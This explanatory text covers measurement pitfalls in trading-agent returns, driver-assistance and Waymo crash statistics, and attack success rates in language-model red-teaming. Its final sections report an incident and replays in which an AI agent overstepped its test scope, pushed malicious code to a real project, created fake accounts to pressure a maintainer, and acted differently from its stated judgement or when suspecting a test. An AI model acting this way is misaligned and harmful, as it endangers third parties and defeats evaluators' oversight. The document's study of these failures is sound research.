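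We can separate good timing from a fixed preference for cash by comparing the agent with a portfolio that always holds the agent's average share of stock. Suppose the market rises 20% in the first half of a year and falls 10% in the second. An agent that holds only stocks in the first half and only cash in the second gains 20%. Its average share of stock is 50%, and a portfolio that held half stocks all year would have gained about 5%, so timing added about 15 points. A regression with fixed exposures would count most of those points as alpha, so a good market timer should have stood out in Wang's results.

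None did, and the agents timed the 2020 crash poorly. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its lowest point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Prompt instructions changed how much the agents held but didn't reliably improve their timing. In a pilot with three models, four rules for limiting risk raised returns by 9.0 points, of which 3.7 came from timing. When Wang repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna and more seeds, the same rules lowered returns by 6.5 points, and timing accounted for 2.2 points of the drop.

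An instruction to always keep 30% in cash, which requires no judgement about the market, raised GPT-5.6 Luna's return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020. In a test of 2022 alone, the gain would have looked like excellent market timing. Crediting an agent with that skill requires a record that includes many market rises and falls, but all 91 of Wang's runs covered the same few.

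## Car automation: crash rates on different roads

A driver-assistance system can look safe because people switch it on where crashes are rare, just as a trading agent can look skilled because the market rose. Crash rates are usually given per mile, which accounts for distance driven but not for differences in the roads, the weather or the age of the cars.

These differences can be large. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of figures for European regulators, covers North American driving from January to October 2025. People driving Teslas by hand had 3.5 times as many major collisions (those that set off an airbag or a similar device) per mile on non-freeway roads as on freeways (motorways). Drivers of early Teslas, which lack automatic emergency braking and other active safety features, had more than twice as many major collisions per mile as drivers of newer ones.

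Suppose a driving system has no effect on safety. With or without it, cars have 20 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 70 on other roads. People use the system mostly on freeways, which make up 90% of its miles but only 30% of the miles they drive by hand. The crash rates are then

with the system: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25

by hand: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 55

The system appears to prevent more than half of all crashes. Standardisation removes this illusion by applying each group's rates to one common mix of roads:

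standardised rate = Σ (share of the common mix on road type i) × (group's crash rate on road type i)

If the common mix is half freeways and half other roads, both groups have a rate of 45. The same method works for weather, time of day or drivers' ages if the data include both crashes and miles for each category.

### The 40% fall after Autosteer

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that follows the traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to keep watching the road. In January 2017 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation it had opened after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) reported that Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". NHTSA counted crashes in which airbags deployed in 43,781 cars and included all miles after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on.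 It did not publish the numbers of crashes or miles.

Quality Control Systems Corporation, a statistics firm, sued for the data and received them in November 2018. Its report *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) gives totals of 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell by 39%, from 133 to 81 crashes per 100 million miles.

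The problem was the mileage figure of 64.8 million. To separate the miles a car drove before Autosteer was installed from those it drove after, NHTSA needed the odometer reading at installation. Tesla had supplied the last reading before installation and the next one after it, but for many cars one or both were missing, or the two were far apart. NHTSA left out the miles it couldn't assign to either period but still counted the crashes.

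| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

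The last two groups added 18 crashes but no miles to the "before" rate. Removing only those crashes reduces the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 22%. In the second group, the gaps between the readings totaled about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the mileage that NHTSA counted before installation. The group's crash rate fell by 77% if all of those miles came after installation, but rose by 61% if they all came before.

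Only the first group had complete mileage, and its rate rose from 76 to 121 crashes per 100 million miles, an increase of 59%. This is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. When two rates rest on a and b crashes, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about

√(1/a + 1/b)

With 32 and 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the increase runs from 4% to 143%. The group may also be unusual, because cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer never entered the data, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. The firm's regression found a larger increase, but it implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash, which the firm took as a possible sign of bad data. The firm pointed out that NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas of the same age that never had Autopilot.

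NHTSA had already backed away from the claim in May 2018, after Tesla cited the 40% figure following another fatal crash. The agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). It said it was reviewing the 2019 reanalysis "with interest", according to Autocar. In Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, Tesla replied that the firm had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 cars. It had, but the other cars lacked the mileage needed to support either conclusion.

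### Autopilot with the roads evened out

From mid-2018 to early 2021, Tesla's quarterly safety reports showed an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than with manual driving using active safety features. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much of this difference came from the roads people drove on in each mode.

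Tesla didn't report crash rates by road type, so Goodall took the missing information from two other studies. In the first, which followed 25 Teslas, many of them around Boston, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30% of hand-driven miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In the second, which recorded 3,500 drivers across the country, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

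In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate was f, and the ratio of 2.01 applied to Teslas too, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

which gives 22.3 for freeways and 44.9 for other roads. Nationally, 28% of driving was on freeways, so the standardised rate is

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The rate for driving by hand hardly changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because the mix of roads driven by hand was already close to the national one. Across all eleven quarters combined, adjusting for road mix reduces Autopilot's lead from 43% to 10%.

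Even Autopilot's 10% lead depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. If crashes were more than about 2.3 times as frequent on other roads as on freeways, Autopilot would come out worse than driving by hand. With the ratio of 3.5 from Tesla's 2025 figures, it would be about a third worse. Using only the national study's airbag crashes, which were slightly more frequent on freeways, would instead put Autopilot 47% ahead, but the study recorded only about nine of them. Goodall used a broader category that seemed closest to Tesla's definition of a crash. These data can't show whether Autopilot made driving safer.

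Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, with few in the high-risk group under 25. With the national mix of ages, their crash rate would be about 11% higher. This adjustment matters when Tesla compares its cars with the US average, but it doesn't change the comparison between Autopilot and hand driving because it affects both equally.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its old reports and merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that the new category averaged 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 48.7 for the old category of driving with active safety features but without Autopilot. The revision increased Autopilot's apparent advantage over the same eleven quarters from 43% to 62%. The merged rate should have stayed close to 48.7, because emergency braking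 is on by default and few drivers turn such features off. In seven of the quarters, the merged rate was higher than the rates for both original categories, which is impossible for an average of the two. Tesla said it had removed duplicate and invalid records, but Goodall could not determine whether this explains the difference.

### What Tesla publishes now

Tesla reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, about nine times the US average distance of 702,000 miles per crash, according to Hareyan in Torque News. The Autopilot figure covers newer cars driven mostly on freeways, while the US average covers cars of all ages on all roads.

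The company gives more detail about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles town streets but still needs an attentive driver. In the November 2025 figures for freeways, cars using FSD went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the US average. Koopman (2025) objected in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old. Cars using FSD went only 1.8 times as far between major collisions as hand-driven Teslas with active safety features. The US average for freeways is also partly guesswork, because Tesla had no suitable national data by road type and divided the overall average in the same proportions as crashes in its own hand-driven fleet.

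The figures for European regulators are better because they include both miles and major collisions for four kinds of road. The manually driven cars in this table have active safety features.

| Road | Share of hand-driven miles | Share of FSD miles | Collisions per 100 million miles, by hand | With FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 45.7% | 63.1% | 21.3 | 11.8 |
| Other main roads | 10.0% | 10.5% | 45.9 | 14.4 |
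| Larger town streets | 33.0% | 22.1% | 76.0 | 38.3 |
| Local streets | 11.3% | 4.3% | 99.9 | 59.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 50.7 | 20.0 |

The bottom row puts FSD's rate 61% below that of driving by hand. Applying FSD's rates to the hand-driven mix of roads gives

0.457 × 11.8 + 0.100 × 14.4 + 0.330 × 38.3 + 0.113 × 59.7 = 26.2

which is 48% below 50.7. Using FSD's mix for both gives 49%, so the choice of mix hardly matters here.

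Most of FSD's lead therefore remains after adjusting for roads, unlike Autopilot's. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may affect when drivers switch FSD on. The FSD figures also come only from cars with a recent version of Tesla's hardware, whereas the 25 billion hand-driven miles seem to cover nearly the whole fleet. These differences would explain the entire gap only if they made hand-driven miles about twice as risky as FSD miles on the same kind of road. That would be a large effect, but early Teslas differ from newer ones by at least that much.

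Some crashes may also be missing from the data or counted in the wrong group. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Senator Markey's office objects that a driver may take over from a dangerous manoeuvre more than five seconds before the crash. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them.

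Koopman concluded that the November figures showed nothing useful about FSD's safety. The later breakdown by road type addresses part of that criticism and makes a real benefit more plausible. But any benefit comes from the car and its supervising driver together, so the figures can't show how safely FSD would drive alone.

### How Waymo chooses its human benchmark

Waymo runs a taxi service with nobody at the wheel, so its results can't be due to a supervising driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. This is a form of standardisation that applies Waymo's own mix of driving locations to both groups.

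The human crash rates come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in each metropolitan area, excluding freeways. Some parts of a city are riskier than others, so Waymo weights the human rates toward the areas where its cars drive most. A city-wide average would be too easy or too hard a standard, depending on where the cars drive.

The two groups also need the same definition of a crash. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, however slight, while many minor human crashes never reach the police. Its main comparisons therefore use crashes in which somebody was hurt, an airbag went off, or somebody was seriously injured or killed. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

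Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 180 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicted about 1,020. That is the 82% reduction in the company's headline. Airbag crashes were also 82% lower, and crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% lower. These are the injury crashes per 100 million miles:

| | Miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
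|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 56 | 195 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 67 | 671 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 86 | 249 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 52 | 325 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 81 | 644 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 67 | 377 | −82% |

The gains varied by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up about half of its remaining injury crashes, and a car has less control over being hit from behind.

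### Company research and outside research

Waymo did the 271-million-mile analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. The largest of these papers covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo has also collaborated on research with the reinsurance company Swiss Re (Quartz, 2026).

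Much of the outside research is older and covers test cars with a person ready to take over. Goodall's review describes a 2017 study that found lower crash rates for Waymo's test cars than for people in the national driving study. However, the national study had recruited many young and old drivers, who crash more, and the 2017 researchers apparently did not correct for this. Goodall's own 2021 study found that other drivers rear-ended automated test cars five times as often as they did human-driven cars, though much of the difference arose because the test cars did more of their driving in cities.

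Waymo publishes the official report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its classifications. Its mileage is harder to check because the federal reporting order doesn't require companies to supply it. Missing mileage data undermined the Autosteer claim, but nothing suggests that Waymo's mileage figures are wrong.

### Testing the 82%

The injury benchmark corrects for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, which implies dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, one for each crash prevented, but about 330 of those crashes would not have been in police records. Some correction is fair, since Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but a national estimate may not suit these five cities.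 The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction.

The total also depends on where Waymo drives. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, because its human benchmark is high. Leaving out San Francisco lowers the reduction to 73%. Also leaving out the correction for unreported crashes lowers it to 60%, which is still large.

So far, the result has not changed as Waymo has grown. It was 82% after about 170 million miles and still 82% after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Each total includes all the earlier miles, which would hide a small decline in new areas. The analysis also doesn't yet cover newer cities such as Houston and Dallas.

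The benchmark is an average across all drivers and cars, including drunk drivers and old cars. If modern safety features halve the crash rate of human drivers, as the comparison between older and newer Teslas loosely suggests, then Waymo's 82% fewer airbag crashes than average would be 64% fewer than people in modern cars. The average is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes Waymo prevents if its rides replace typical driving. The 64% figure is more relevant to a careful driver with a new car who is deciding whether to take a taxi.

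Serious crashes are much rarer, so chance matters more. Waymo had about 3 where the benchmark predicted 58. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count alone, the reduction lies between about 85% and 99%. Single cities show much less. In Atlanta's first 5.4 million miles, typical drivers would have had 1.2 serious crashes and Waymo had none, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). When the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is

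e^−λ

For 1.2 expected crashes, this is 30%, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had the same record.

By the same formula, a record with no fatal crashes is convincing only if human drivers would have had about three over the same distance. Goodall cites a calculation that 100 cars would have to drive non-stop for 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that they match the national fatality rate. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 270 million miles, close to Waymo's current total, and a single death would increase the distance needed. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show how much Waymo reduces fatal crashes alone.

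None of these benchmarks covers freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all of whom work at Waymo, calculated human freeway crash rates from data in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas for use in future comparisons. But Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after several of its cars entered a construction closure and California barred them from the state's freeways, as Fortune reported that month. Waymo said the incident caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not have counted in any of these crash rates. Even without the pause, the evidence would have grown slowly, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile.

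## Tests of harmful behaviour: how prompts and repeated tries change the rate

Safety testers often report how frequently a language model does something harmful, such as helping a user plan a fraud. This rate depends on which requests the testers chose, how many times they tried each one, the sampling settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the errors of the person or program that judged the answers.

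When testers deliberately try to get harmful answers, they report their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is usually the share of requests on which the testers succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow.

### From one try to a hundred

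If a model has a chance p of giving a harmful answer on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it gives none in k tries is (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This is pass@k from the first section, with a harmful answer counted as a success. If p is 1%, the chance of no harmful answer in 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

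| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The single-try rate is the right measure for a user who asks once, but the rate over many tries is more realistic for someone who is determined to get a harmful answer and can keep asking.

### Why the average chance misleads

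The formula applies to one request at a time. Testers often know only the average chance over many requests, and putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer if the requests differ. Suppose three models each face the same 100 requests:

| | Chance of a harmful answer per try | Average | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% on every request | 1% | 63 |
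| Model B | 10% on ten requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 10 |
| Model C | 100% on one request, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1 |

Averaging first would predict 63 for all three. The right order is to apply the formula to each request and then average the results. Averaging first overestimates the result whenever the requests differ, and never underestimates it. Trying each request only once can't distinguish the models, because each would give one harmful answer on average.

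Chouldechova and colleagues tested older Llama 2 chat models on 100 requests under 49 sampling settings, collecting 49 answers to each request under each setting. The single-try rate of harmful answers stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of a harmful answer on many requests, but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others.

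A small shift of this kind can have a large effect over repeated tries. If the chances of a harmful answer to two requests change from 40% and 0% to 35% and 5%, the average is still 20%. But the average chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 tries at each request rises from 50% to 96%.

### When two rates can be compared

People use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients it had. Measurement validity requires each rate to accurately measure its intended quantity. To meet both conditions, testers have to specify what counts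 as harmful, which population of requests the rates describe, and what resources the attacker has.

One published comparison of two attack methods on the same model gave them different numbers of tries. The new method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. But the researchers collected 392 answers per request with the new method and used the one that looked most harmful, while they collected only one answer per request with the rival. If a request had just a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, 392 tries would produce at least one 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but these two rates don't show that it is.

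Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any attack method. They sent each of another study's 160 requests, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had scored 88% on the same model, give or take 4 points, also with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies' judges were not identical. Still, a study that reports the best of many tries should show that its method beats simple repetition.

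The 160 requests also had a validity problem. Each was meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, yet models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, with no attack. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were categorised as political activities, where the original study had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of these ten. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model could therefore have lowered its compliance rate on this test by refusing harmless requests.

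### Errors by the judge

Judges vary in leniency, as the section on language-model judges described, but a judge can also make different errors on different models. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, the reported rate will on average be

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The error rates in this table follow from their figures.

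| | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

B looks 14 points worse than A, and adding more requests would not change that. Something similar happened in a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Testers can correct the rate if they check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each model:

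α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest, the reported rate is 2.9% and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. Repeated tries make at least one false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random would flag at least one of 392 answers 98% of the time, even if all of them were harmless.

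### Replaying one incident

An agent that works for hours can also cause harm that nobody asked for, and testers may see it only once. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing how well models could find hidden data in a simulated computer network. It ran such tests at the time with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*.

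Across 122 runs of seven models, the institute found ten in which a model went beyond the test's intended scope. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

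Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). UK AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

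The most serious attack occurred in one of 43 runs, which is compatible with any rate from under 0.1% to about 12%. UK AISI therefore replayed the situation. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October, summarises the results, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives them in full.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the harness periodically replaces the run's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, gave it to a model and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program with no internet access simulated the results of the model's commands.

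They also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran 225 replays per model, 25 at each of nine levels from zero to 16 clarifications in steps of two. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of the replays, counting preparations as well as attempts.

The clarifications did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. It continued to attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with an interval from about 3% to 31%). The explicit ban clearly helped, but 25 replays are too few to tell how often the ban would fail.

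The researchers also paused the task at the same point and asked the models about the situation. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked when it resumed the task. Testers who relied on its answers would have badly underestimated how often it attacked. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour remained clear in three models and was slight or absent in the others.

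These figures measure how often a model continues an attack that is already under way. The replays began after Mythos 5 had opened a fake account and approached the maintainer. The other models inherited that plan, and some might never have started it.

### A hundred new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated security challenges to measure how often models start such attacks. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and they ran every model on each challenge two to five times. The last column shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

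| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The July incident was therefore not a fluke, but a 60% rate should not be expected in ordinary use. All the scenarios were security challenges in which the permitted approaches had already failed, which is when an agent is most likely to try one that isn't permitted.

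The rate also depends on which step counts as a failure. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but attempted delivery in only 8%. In 153 of its 200 runs, it reached the limit on how much text it could take in, so it might have gone further in a longer test. This limit can make an agent look safer, much as running out of time on Terminal-Bench makes one look less capable.

### What zero failures show

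Two of the models never attempted delivery, but their true rates may not be zero. If the chance of a failure is p in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

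By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. That limit is 1% for Opus 5.5's 300 runs and 0.6% for GPT-5.5's 500. At a rate of 1% per run, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs would be 63%, so even 300 runs without a failure can't rule out that a failure is more likely than not in the next 100.

The bounds should be higher, because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, repeating the scenario adds no information, and the bound for both models is 3%. The correct bound is between 1% and 3% for Opus 5.5, and between 0.6% and 3% for GPT-5.5.

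The rule also applies only to conditions like those in the test. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might attack in an environment with fewer obstacles, so its clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, also found no confirmed case of sabotage when four models worked as coding assistants on safety research. UK AISI cautions that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success. More runs of the same scenarios would lower the statistical upper bound on the sabotage rate but would not address this concern.

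### Models that suspect a test

A model may attack a target in a setting it classifies as fake but leave the same target alone in reality, which makes the measured rate too high. The rate can also be too low, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs that testers are watching for bad behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% may be too high for the first reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. But the attacks broke the rules GPT-6 Astra had been given, whether or not the targets were real.

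Tests may instead understate how often the newer Claude models attack. These models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model respects its limits) much more often. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, its measured rate will be 3%, but the rate could be close to 60% in real use, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

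Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation, and the published rates are compatible with both.

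Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers named alignment as at least part of the purpose. The question itself may have suggested the idea.

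Testers also shouldn't dismiss an attack because the model called its target simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said this about a real person. One of its most common arguments was that the project's maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating attacks like these as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model says about its surroundings.
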